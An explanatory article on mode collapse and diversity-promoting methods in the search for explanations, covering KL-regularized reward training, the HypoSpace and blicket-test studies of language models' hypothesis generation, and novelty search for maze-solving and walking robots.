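# Mode collapse and diversity-promoting objectives in the search for varied explanations

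## Why a search for explanations can end with only one

Mode collapse is the tendency of a search, or of a trained model, to concentrate on one or a few kinds of answer when other good kinds exist. It occurs in image generators, evolutionary algorithms and language models trained with rewards. It often does little harm, as when a programmer needs only one function to sort a list. The harm is greater when the task is to explain something, because most sets of observations permit several explanations, and a person who sees only one may assume the question is settled.

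### The parts of a search

A search needs candidates, which are the explanations, programs, behaviours or answers it may propose. It also needs a reward, which is a number that scores each candidate, and a rule for proposing the next candidates based on earlier scores.

One such rule imitates evolution. In the usual cycle, as described in *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026), the algorithm keeps a population of candidates, alters some of them slightly (mutation), gives each variant a score (its fitness), and selects the best for the next round. If the candidates are short programs, a mutation might change a plus sign to a minus sign.

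The other common rule uses a policy, the probability distribution from which a trained model draws its candidates. A language model asked the same question a hundred times, for example, will give some answers often and others once or never. In reinforcement learning, the model draws candidates, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high scorers become more likely. Where answers can be checked automatically, as in much of mathematics and programming, the score, or reward, is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

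A mode is a group of similar candidates that all score well or are all likely. The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, which are image generators trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) called the same failure "the Helvetica scenario". Complete collapse onto a single image is rare, according to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many pictures of the same dog from different angles, just as a search for explanations may produce ten rewordings of one hypothesis.

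*Generative AI mode collapse* applies the term "mode collapse" to language models that lose variety after training on human preferences. In one of its examples, a model asked for unrhymed poetry goes back to rhyming. Users easily miss the loss of variety because each answer looks fine by itself, and the sameness is visible only across many answers.

Collapse is easy to confuse with getting stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. A walker in fog who always steps uphill can get stuck this way on top of a foothill.

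Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over candidates. If π(a) is the probability of candidate a, the entropy is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

A policy that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. With three equally likely answers, entropy is about 1.10 (using natural logarithms), and with a split of 98%, 1% and 1% it drops to about 0.11. But entropy doesn't measure differences in meaning, so a policy that phrases one idea in a thousand ways has high entropy even though all its answers belong to a single mode.

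Developers who train a model with rewards often want it to stay close to the reference model, the model as it was before that training, so that it keeps writing grammatical sentences, for instance. They therefore subtract a KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the quantity that training maximises as

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

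KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over answers y sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference model have the same distribution, and it grows as the two distributions diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

It would be natural to expect this penalty to protect variety as well as grammar. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) breaks it into two pieces:

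−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(a) log π_ref(a).

The entropy term favours an even spread. The remaining sum favours whatever the reference model already made likely, which may be very uneven. The same paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the best policy then gives every answer a probability above zero, provided the reference model did. GX-Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which every high-reward answer must have a high probability. An answer with a probability of one in a million meets the first standard, but a person who reads a hundred samples will almost certainly never see it.

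### Three rules for the same three observations

Suppose a machine takes in a number and returns a number. It returns 1 when given 1, 10 or 100. What is the machine doing?

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, a method for scoring sets of hypotheses, use these observations and offer three rules that fit. The machine may always return 1. It may reverse the digits, since 10 backwards is 01, which is just 1. Or it may divide the number by itself. The rules part company on inputs that nobody has tried yet:

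| Rule | 1 | 10 | 100 | 12 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse the digits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| Divide the number by itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is not enough to determine what one should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with shopping. Someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2 did not buy six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

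More data helps but doesn't solve the problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this implies little about science in general, which seldom consists of fitting curves, but the problem applies fully to the number machine. The practical solution is to limit the space of explanations, for example to programs below a certain length. All the explanations in that space that fit the observations make up the admissible set, and it then makes sense to ask how much of that set a search has found.

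A reward for fit gives 1 to a rule that reproduces all three observations and 0 to any other. "Always 1", "reverse the digits" and "divide the number by itself" each earn 1. A policy that proposes "always 1" every time therefore has an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that proposes each of the three rules a third of the time. A policy that has found "always 1" can't raise its average reward above 1 by also finding digit reversal. Searching for it would lower the average, because most of the untested rules along the way fail on some observation and score 0.

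Scoring against a reference answer makes this problem worse. Many benchmarks for this kind of reasoning accept only the rule an annotator had in mind. He et al. found that such scoring marks around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses wrong.

### What a set of rivals is for

When several rules fit, taking the simplest is often sensible, but this skips the step of generating the alternatives. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models infer explanations, separates generating hypotheses from selecting the best one. Simplicity is a criterion for selection, so it applies only to hypotheses that have already been generated. If the generator produces only one, it has in effect already determined the choice.

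The classic argument for considering several explanations at once is *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), by the geologist Thomas Chamberlin. He described how an investigator grows fond of a first explanation, notices the facts that suit it and neglects the rest, until a premature guess becomes a "ruling theory". Chamberlin thought a single working hypothesis only partly solved this problem, because it so easily becomes a ruling theory. He recommended proposing every rational explanation at the outset, so that the investigator becomes "the parent of a family of hypotheses".

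Much of Chamberlin's argument is about human affection, which evolutionary algorithms don't have, but other parts still apply. Whether a person or an algorithm is investigating, pursuing a single hypothesis leaves equally important lines of inquiry unexplored. Chamberlin also observed that people who keep several possibilities in mind are more likely to notice gaps in their knowledge. Among the drawbacks he listed, the method is hard to put into words and can lead to indecision when a quick decision would be better. The competing hypotheses are also not always mutually exclusive. Chamberlin had three explanations for the basins of the Great Lakes (old river valleys, scouring by ice, and a sagging crust) and believed that all of them had contributed.

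In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt set out a procedure for testing a family of hypotheses. Scientists devise alternative hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that survive. Platt attributed the rapid progress of molecular biology to this habit. For example, after Watson and Crick proposed that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl found a way to label the strands and showed that they separate.

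The procedure is almost trivial on the number machine. If an input of 12 produces 21, the constant rule and the division rule are wrong. If it produces 1, digit reversal is wrong, and an input of 0 will distinguish between the other two. Someone who has considered only the constant rule, "always 1", has no particular reason to try either input.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that any experiment could be so decisive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a failed prediction shows that at least one of a group of assumptions is wrong, but not which one. He also held that refuting one of two theories of light does not prove the other, since light might be something else entirely. The problem of hidden assumptions is minor for a machine that maps numbers to numbers, but in every case there could be a rival that nobody has thought of, which is a reason to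 generate a wider range of explanations.

The rival explanations must also make different predictions under the conditions that matter. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) had two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, look for an unknown equation by choosing their own experiments. The true curve was a smooth decay with one narrow peak, which covered 7% of the range of one variable and was missing from the starting data. In each of 12 rounds, a model could propose up to three equations and chose two new conditions to measure. A standard score ranked the equations and penalized every extra parameter, so the top-ranked equations were smooth curves that agreed with one another exactly where the peak lay.

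GPT-6.1-Sol mostly measured near the point where its leading equations disagreed most, much like Platt's procedure. It solved none of the 32 trials. Before it reached the peak region, the largest disagreement among its top three equations was typically smaller than the noise in a single measurement. Sonnet 5.5 followed disagreement less closely and solved seven. Choosing points at random would have put a measurement in the peak region in 82% of trials, compared with 59% for Sonnet 5.5 and 3% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

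The trials used only one artificial system, and Cang's remedy is to spread early measurements across the gaps in the data, so they do not show that more varied equations would have made the search succeed. They do show that an experiment can do little to distinguish between near-copies, so some researchers measure the variety of hypotheses by their predictions, regardless of wording.

Even when no further experiment is possible, a set of rival explanations is useful because it expresses uncertainty, a property that GX-Chen and colleagues call fundamental to scientific discovery. A system that has only the constant rule will answer 1 when asked about 12, with no sign of doubt. A system that has all three rules can report that the observations leave both 1 and 21 open. It should not report odds of two to one, because the number of rules that give an answer is not a measure of that answer's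 probability.

### Three possible causes

The search may get stuck. In that case, digit reversal is among the explanations it could find, but each small change to "always 1" breaks the fit, so the search never gets there. Researchers commonly attribute collapse to too little exploration, though *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* calls that explanation incomplete. If too little exploration is the cause in a given case, larger jumps or more randomness should help.

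The objective itself may favour one form of explanation. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the best-scoring policy would be varied even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) links the low entropy of many language models to training on a single number. More exploration would not fix this kind of collapse, so researchers would have to change what they reward.

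The narrowing may also predate the search, if the generator favoured simple forms from the start. Donaghy and Rastogi point out that every language model has its own biases about what a program looks like, which come from its training data, architecture and alignment. When one model proposes all the candidates, its blind spots become permanent gaps in the results. If a model proposes digit reversal only once in ten thousand tries, a reward for fit can seldom act on it.

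These causes can be hard to separate. In Cang's trials, the models rarely proposed an equation with a peak before they had measured a peak, and the ranking would have penalized such an equation if they had proposed one.

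## Language models asked for every explanation that fits

Measuring how much of an admissible set a model finds requires a complete list of that set, which researchers almost never have in real science. For *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed puzzles small enough for a computer to list every explanation that fits, and asked seven language models for many different explanations of each puzzle. The test uses no evolutionary algorithm or reward, so the results reflect only what the models generate before any search begins.

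### Puzzles with a complete list of answers

The answer to a causal puzzle is a graph whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others and never form a loop. When an experimenter disturbs one variable, everything downstream of it changes, and the observations record these changes. Suppose that disturbing A changes B and C. Five graphs fit. In one, A affects B and C directly, with no arrow between them. The other four are the chains A → B → C and A → C → B, each with or without an extra arrow from A to the last variable. If disturbing B then changes C, only the two graphs containing A → B → C remain. No further experiment of this kind can separate them, because disturbing any one variable has the same effects in both.

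In the block puzzles, the model gets a view of a grid from above and has to propose what is stacked on it. Blocks can't float, so if stacks can be up to three blocks high, each occupied square has three possible heights, and three occupied squares allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures.

In the genetic puzzles, each answer is a logical formula that predicts whether offspring show a trait from whether each parent does. Formulas combine the two inputs with operators such as AND, OR and NOT, up to a maximum depth. The scoring program counts "x AND y" and "y AND x" as one formula, but it removes only a few such trivial variations. It counts NOT (x AND y) and (NOT x) OR (NOT y) as two formulas, although they agree in every case. Two parents who each have or lack a trait give only four cases, and there are only 16 ways to assign outcomes to four cases, so a long list of admissible formulas must contain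 many that make identical predictions. Chen and colleagues treat these as different mechanisms, which is reasonable in biology, but no cross between parents would show which one is right.

### Validity, uniqueness and recovery

Three measures describe a list of N proposals:

- validity = proposals that fit the observations ÷ N
- uniqueness = proposals that differ from all earlier ones ÷ N
- recovery = distinct proposals that fit ÷ size of the admissible set

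For the number machine that returned 1 for 1, 10 and 100, the admissible set might contain just three rules: "always 1", "reverse the digits" and "divide the number by itself". A model proposes "always 1" twice, then "double the number". Two of the three proposals fit, so validity is 67%. Two were new when they appeared, so uniqueness is also 67%. But the model has found only one of the three admissible rules, so recovery is 33%.

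In most of the tests, the number of proposals equals the size of the admissible set, so a model reaches full recovery only if every proposal is valid and none is repeated. The share it misses is the sum of the share of proposals that are invalid (1 − validity) and the share that repeat an earlier valid proposal (validity − recovery).

Realistic problems don't come with a complete list of explanations, so benchmarks for them need another way to judge breadth. *Before the Action* (2026) uses a rubric that rewards covering several directions that the context supports and penalizes rewording the same claim, with no fixed limit on the number of hypotheses. GEAR, the scoring method of He and colleagues, also works without reference answers. Neither can measure what fraction of all possible explanations a model missed.

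### Whether a model sees its earlier proposals

It matters a great deal whether a model can see what it has already proposed. Chen and colleagues describe their procedure in two ways. They define their measures using independent draws from a fixed prompt, but their definition of the puzzles gives the model the history of its proposals, and they later call the ordinary procedure "memory-based". The appendix refers readers to an online repository for the full prompts.

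On the puzzles with 27 block structures, Grok 4 recovered 99.8% of them on average. Rolling a fair 27-sided die 27 times shows about 64% of its faces on average, and the chance of seeing all of them is around 2 in 100 billion. Independent draws could not plausibly have produced Grok 4's result, so the models almost certainly had access to their earlier proposals.

The die is also a useful yardstick for the other results. It has no preferences and no memory, and it makes no mistakes.

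### What the models recovered

On causal graphs with six variables, the hardest of the original causal puzzles, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each recovered at least 99% of the admissible set. GPT-4o proposed valid graphs 72.8% of the time but recovered only 6.7%, because it kept proposing the same ones. Since the best models had little room left to improve, Chen and colleagues gave them larger admissible sets. All three stayed 100% valid, so every missing explanation in this table is due to repetition:

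| | Recovery of 160 causal graphs | Recovery of 125 block structures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok 4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |
| Fair die, same number of rolls | 63% | 63% |

Chen and colleagues call this mode collapse. It is a mild case, since even Grok 4's 57.7% amounts to about 92 different graphs, while a model that kept repeating the same five would have recovered 3%. But if the models could see their earlier proposals here too, they gained little from it, and Grok 4 recovered fewer causal graphs than rolling the die would have. This may be because checking a new graph against a hundred earlier ones is hard. If so, some of the repetition comes from failing to notice duplicates and not from a preference for certain graphs.

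The genetic puzzles produced much lower scores. At the hardest level, the proposals divide as follows, with the middle column calculated as validity minus recovery:

| Model | New and valid (recovery) | Valid but repeated | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 17.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.4% | 4.8% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.0% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
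| Claude Opus 4 | 23.8% | 13.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 54.0% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.0% | 55.6% | 33.4% |

GPT-4o would rank first and Llama second, ahead of GPT-5, on a benchmark that checked only whether answers fit, but they rank last on recovery. Their results are a clear case of mode collapse, because more than half of their proposals repeat a valid formula.

Invalid answers lowered recovery far more than valid repeats did for Gemini, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, so Chen and colleagues warn that low recovery does not prove mode collapse. But invalidity and repetition overlap. Nearly half of Gemini's proposals were invalid, but only 1.5% were both invalid and new. The rest of its invalid answers must have repeated earlier mistakes or been too malformed to count as new, as one might expect if the model had run out of formulas.

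The benchmark also includes real data on six yeast genes involved in moving material around the cell. The observations record whether yeast survives without each gene and without seven pairs of them. Each pair added to the observations reduced the number of Boolean hypotheses that fit, and the largest reduction came from a pair whose joint removal kills the cell. GPT-5 and Grok 4 recovered every remaining hypothesis, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini recovered 85.7%. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama produced no valid ones. The scores are all multiples of one seventh, which is consistent with only seven hypotheses remaining, so complete recovery here does not contradict the losses on sets of 125 and 160.

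All seven models date from May 2024 to August 2025, and current models would probably score higher. But the drop from 99% to about 70% on larger sets suggests that better models may only delay the point at which repetition starts. Repetition is still common. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), a study based on two collections of machine-learning results, a system generated 240 hypotheses that contained 93 distinct claims. However, those hypotheses came from many separate runs, and repeats between runs are less surprising than repeats within a single list.

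### Why more samples add so little

A short calculation shows why asking again and again is a poor way to find rare explanations. Suppose a model has K favoured hypotheses with a combined probability of α, and it makes N draws from the same distribution. However many draws land on the favoured hypotheses, they can yield at most K different ones. Every other draw yields at most one new hypothesis. A draw misses the favoured group with probability 1 − α, so on average N(1 − α) draws do so. Therefore

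expected number of distinct hypotheses ≤ K + N(1 − α).

If a model puts 99% of its probability on five hypotheses, 100 draws give at most 5 + 100 × 0.01 = 6 distinct hypotheses on average, and 300 draws give at most 8. Reaching an average of 160 would take at least 15,500 draws, and that many would be enough only if every draw outside the five produced a new, valid hypothesis.

The bound applies when someone asks a model the same question in many fresh conversations. It does not apply directly when the model can see its earlier proposals, because the model can then move probability away from them. The bound holds whatever made the distribution uneven, so a low count of distinct hypotheses is not evidence for any particular cause.

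### A preference for simple hypotheses

The models tended to find simple explanations and miss complex ones. Chen and colleagues divided the genetic formulas into simple ones, with up to three operators, and complex ones, with four or five. At the hardest level, almost all the valid formulas that the models proposed were simple. GPT-5 recovered 68% of the simple formulas and Gemini 67%, but all seven models recovered 0% of the complex ones.

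The bias was weaker in the causal puzzles and depended on the model. About 53% of the admissible graphs with six variables were complex, meaning they had more than three arrows. This estimate is based on the models that recovered nearly all of the admissible graphs. GPT-5, Gemini and Grok 4 recovered at least 98% of the complex graphs. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 96% of the simple graphs but 66% of the complex ones, and Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of the simple graphs and 36% of the complex ones. Only 7% of GPT-4o's valid graphs were complex.

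Chen and colleagues gave three models a genetic puzzle with one observation and 40 admissible formulas, and asked them to explain their reasoning. All three started with formulas that had few operators and stopped before properly exploring those with four or five, where most of the answers lay. GPT-4o found 9 of the 40 and stopped with wording that implied it had covered every possibility. Grok 4 found 22 and Gemini 23, and their wording implied that the list was long enough. These reasons for stopping come from a keyword search on a single puzzle, so they are only a rough guide, but a model's assurance that its list is complete is clearly unreliable.

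These 40 formulas make at most eight different sets of predictions, because the single observation fixes the outcome of one of the four parental cases and leaves three open. A scientist planning the next experiment would care more about how many of those eight sets a model covered than about how many formulas it wrote. A list of nine formulas could cover all eight.

A language model can prefer simple hypotheses and still fail to find the simplest one that works. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) generated reasoning problems and checked whether models' explanations were correct and as simple as possible. The models managed this in simple scenarios but struggled in complex ones, even after training with verifiable rewards.

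### Randomness, larger budgets and prompts by complexity

The simplest remedy is to make the model more random. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how it picks each piece of text. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over the options, and a lower top-p removes the unlikely ones. Chen and colleagues varied both for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini on the hardest genetic puzzles, and neither had a consistent effect. As temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.7 to 1.0, Gemini's recovery went from 46.0% to 49.9% to 50.3%, while Claude's went from 23.0% to 17.1% to 24.9%. Standard deviations between runs were 4.5 to 21 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest benefit but probably not a large one.

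Tripling the number of proposals raised Claude's recovery by 1.8 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.4 and Gemini's by 9.9. Extra proposals can't reduce recovery within a single run, because formulas already found still count. The declines must come from differences between runs, caused either by chance or by the models handling a larger request differently.

Chen and colleagues then tried prompting by complexity level, which they call complexity-stratified decoding. They asked for formulas with no operators, then for formulas with exactly one, and so on up to the maximum. Their percentages match an admissible set of 78 formulas, 49 simple and 29 complex, which makes it possible to express the results as counts:

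| Model | Simple, ordinary prompt | Complex, ordinary prompt | Simple, by level | Complex, by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 26 | 0 | 24 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Grok 4 improved most on complex formulas, from 0% to 17.2%, though that is only five formulas out of 29. Four models improved overall. The two that had found the most formulas, GPT-5 and Gemini, found fewer simple formulas and gained almost no others, and DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. If a preference for short formulas were the only obstacle, an explicit request for long ones should have removed it, so the results suggest that most of these models also had trouble writing long formulas that fit.

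Chen and colleagues divided the proposals among the levels in proportion to the number of admissible formulas at each level, which they knew only because they had the complete list. A scientist with an unsolved problem wouldn't have that list. They could give each level an equal share instead, much as some quality-diversity methods keep a separate place for candidates of each complexity, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

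### The same narrowing during experiments

In HypoSpace, the model receives all its observations at the start. Investigators who choose their own experiments have a further problem, because the hypotheses they consider affect which data they collect. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a text version of the blicket test, a task from child psychology. Some objects are "blickets", which make a machine light up. Under an OR rule, any one blicket on the machine is enough, while an AND rule requires all the blickets to be on it at once. The investigator puts objects on the machine and takes them off, watches the light, and finally has to identify the blickets.

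Eight objects give 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of blickets, and with two possible rules that makes 512 hypotheses. GX-Chen and colleagues wrote a program that always chose the action with the highest expected information gain, which here means the one expected to rule out the most hypotheses. It identified the blickets every time under both rules. The language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did systematically worse under the AND rule.

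The models did poorly partly because they chose poor experiments. When the researchers gave every model the same ready-made observations, the models were more accurate under the AND rule with observations collected by the program than with those collected by GPT-4o. But most models still made errors, and GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR, so it was also drawing the wrong conclusions from good data. In one transcript, where objects 2 and 5 were the blickets under an AND rule, GPT-4o falsely stated that object 2 had lit the machine by itself and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket.

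Another experiment used evidence that left two explanations open. Objects A and B each failed to light the machine alone, and A and C together lit it. Nobody tried C alone, so either C is the only blicket, or A and C are both blickets and the machine needs both. The models had already seen the same machine work with other objects, in some trials clearly under an AND rule. Most models still tended to answer that A was not a blicket, as human adults do. Four-year-old children more often applied the AND rule to the new objects.

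GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the bias from text written by adults, but they present this as speculation.

Their remedy is to keep a written list of rival hypotheses. The model writes each hypothesis as a short Python program, and the system discards exact duplicates and runs the rest against the observations so far. It moves programs that make a wrong prediction to a list of eliminated hypotheses. The model then chooses an action meant to disprove some of the survivors, or writes new hypotheses if none survive. Each listed hypothesis has equal weight, so a list of t hypotheses has an entropy of log t. An AND hypothesis therefore counts as much as an OR hypothesis, even if the model would have proposed the OR hypothesis much more readily. The models explored more efficiently and no longer did worse under the AND rule when they started with enough distinct hypotheses.

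This result also depended on knowing what form the answers take. The prompt limited the model to hypotheses in which either one blicket or all of them must be on the machine, so it supplied both possible rules. That is fair when someone already knows the space of explanations, but it doesn't test what happens when the right kind of explanation is missing from that space. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews tests of this kind and finds no system that could revise its hypothesis space once that space proved inadequate.

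Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, ran a version with four objects, in which full success required naming both the right objects and the right rule. GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 trials under AND and in all 24 under OR. DeepSeek's reasoning model succeeded in 8 of 24 under AND and all 24 under OR. Human adults who chose their own tests succeeded in 34 of 51 cases under AND and 48 of 51 under OR.

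Samiei and colleagues also argue that AND rules are harder to establish. If A alone lights the machine, an investigator learns a lot, but if A and B light it together, the cause could be A, B or the combination. GX-Chen and colleagues' program needed a similar number of actions for either rule, which shows that a perfect investigator would not find AND rules much harder. But people and models are not perfect investigators, and some of the gap may reflect the extra work rather than a bias against AND.

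### Whether reward training is to blame

Neither benchmark compares the same model before and after reward training, so neither can show that rewards caused the narrowing. In HypoSpace, reasoning models, which developers typically train with verifiable rewards, recovered more of the admissible sets than GPT-4o and Llama did. But those models also write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and they differ in size and training data, so reward training might still have reduced their variety while these other differences more than made up for it.

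GX-Chen and colleagues found a hint of the opposite. When they set OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini to reason for longer, the models ruled out hypotheses more slowly under the AND rule. The researchers suggest that the models may have become too specialized in the verifiable tasks OpenAI trained them on, or that longer reasoning may strengthen an existing preference for OR, but they tested neither explanation.

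## A robot in a maze: local optima and novelty search

One way to test whether a reward narrows a search is to change only the reward. Lehman and Stanley (2011) did this with simulated robots in *Abandoning Objectives*. They attributed the failures they saw to local optima. Their remedy, novelty search, rewards only new behaviour, regardless of the objective.

### Stuck in a dead end

A robot has a fixed time to get from one point in a maze to another. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more act as a compass towards the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. Each candidate is one such network, and its fitness is

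f = b − d,

where d is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.

This distance is a straight line that ignores walls, so a robot that drives into a dead end beside the goal scores well even though it can get no closer. Suppose a mutation makes the network turn away from the dead end and follow the first part of the real route. The robot now finishes further from the goal, so the new network scores lower and is unlikely to have offspring. The dead end is a local optimum. Fitness would rise again only after several more changes, but the search tends to discard this first one.

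Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. A deceptive objective leads the search in the wrong direction. An older definition, from the computer scientist David Goldberg, concerned small groups of genes that don't produce the best solution when combined. The newer definition is easier to grasp but hard to apply in advance, because it identifies deception by a search's failure. Lehman and Stanley accept that nobody can know in general how an algorithm will do on a problem without running it.

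They use "stepping stones" to mean the intermediate candidates that lead to a solution, such as a network that gets halfway along the right route and stops. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person pulls their fingers apart. To escape, the person has to push their fingers together first, which looks like a step backwards. An objective that measures only how far apart the fingers are would penalize this move.

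Older remedies try to keep the population varied. Fitness sharing, for example, makes similar candidates compete with one another, usually by dividing a candidate's fitness by roughly the number of candidates like it. If ten near-identical networks each have a fitness of 50, each counts for about 5, and a different network with a fitness of 20 can survive alongside them. But fitness still guides the search, so if the maze is full of dead ends, the population may spread out over several of them. These methods also often judge similarity by genes, and two networks with very different wiring can still drive the robot into the same corner.

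Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but this may not be enough to escape if local optima are everywhere. Researchers can also set a series of easier goals, but then they have to know the intermediate steps beforehand.

### Rewarding only difference

Novelty search keeps the evolutionary algorithm and replaces the fitness score. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run every candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. In the maze, the description is the robot's final position.
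2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates, and find the k most similar ones. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15.
3. Take the average distance to those k neighbours as the novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the candidates with the highest scores.

The score of a behaviour x is therefore

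ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on.

In a simple example, a robot moves along a line, earlier robots stopped at 1, 2 and 3, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 is 0.5 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. A robot that stops at 8 is 5 from one neighbour and 6 from the other, so it scores the average, 5.5. The robot at 8 would score higher even if the goal were at 2.5, because the search uses the goal only to decide when to stop.

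Lehman and Stanley included the archive to keep the population from returning to behaviours it had already explored. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, consider this explanation incomplete. They argue that backtracking is often useful and that the archive can even make it possible. In their view, a key effect of the archive is to offset biases in exploration, such as those from a poor measure of behaviour.

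The archive may also matter less than the original design suggests. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) ran novelty search in six mazes in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*. An archive of randomly chosen candidates generally worked better than an archive of the most novel ones. With k = 5 and no archive, the success rate was not significantly different from the best rate with either kind of archive.

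### Results in two mazes and on two legs

Lehman and Stanley tested a medium maze and a hard one. Both had dead ends leading towards the goal, but in the hard maze a search had to pass through areas of much lower fitness to succeed. For each maze and each type of reward, they ran 40 searches, each testing up to 250,000 networks. A robot that finished within five units of the goal counted as a solution. As a control, they ran searches that gave every network a random score.

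| Reward | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations, medium | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search took 35,109 evaluations on average when it solved the hard maze. The paper elsewhere gives the number of successful searches for closeness to the goal as 4 of 40, but with either count the objective was no more useful than a random score. These searches already included fitness sharing, which is built into NEAT, the evolutionary algorithm that Lehman and Stanley used throughout. Sharing based on genes was therefore not enough to get past this dead end.

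The random scores removed the pull of the dead end, but the search still failed 36 times out of 40. Adding randomness was not enough here, though it is an obvious remedy for a stuck search. In the six-maze comparison, Gomes and colleagues found that higher mutation rates did not help novelty search either, and that it explored less evenly as the rate rose.

*Novelty search*, a theoretical paper, argues that novelty search does better than random selection because, in the long run, it behaves like uniform random search over behaviours. An algorithm can't sample behaviours directly because it can change only the genes, and many different networks may end up in the same corner of the maze. Picking networks at random would visit that corner repeatedly, whereas novelty search moves on from it.

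In the second, harder experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, sensing only whether each foot was touching the ground. Almost every early network made the robot fall over. A reward for distance favours the network that makes it fall furthest forward, which is unlikely to lead to walking, and penalizes a network that starts to swing its legs rhythmically but lets it topple sooner. For novelty search, Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second.

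Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, and those from the distance reward covered 2.88 metres. The best single results were 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 metres for the distance reward. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search had a smaller advantage here than in the hard maze, but distance was the most natural objective available, and no one had designed the task around a dead end.

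### When simple behaviours run out

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty moves from simple behaviours to complex ones, rather than wandering forever, because there are only so many simple ways to behave. Once the robot has fallen forwards, backwards and sideways, falling again scores low for novelty, and the next new behaviour is to stay upright for a while. Later, the only new behaviour left may be to walk.

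This argument depends partly on NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Small networks can produce only fairly simple behaviour, so the search finds simple behaviours first. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) adds that a larger network survives only if its behaviour is new, so complexity grows only where it helps produce new behaviour.

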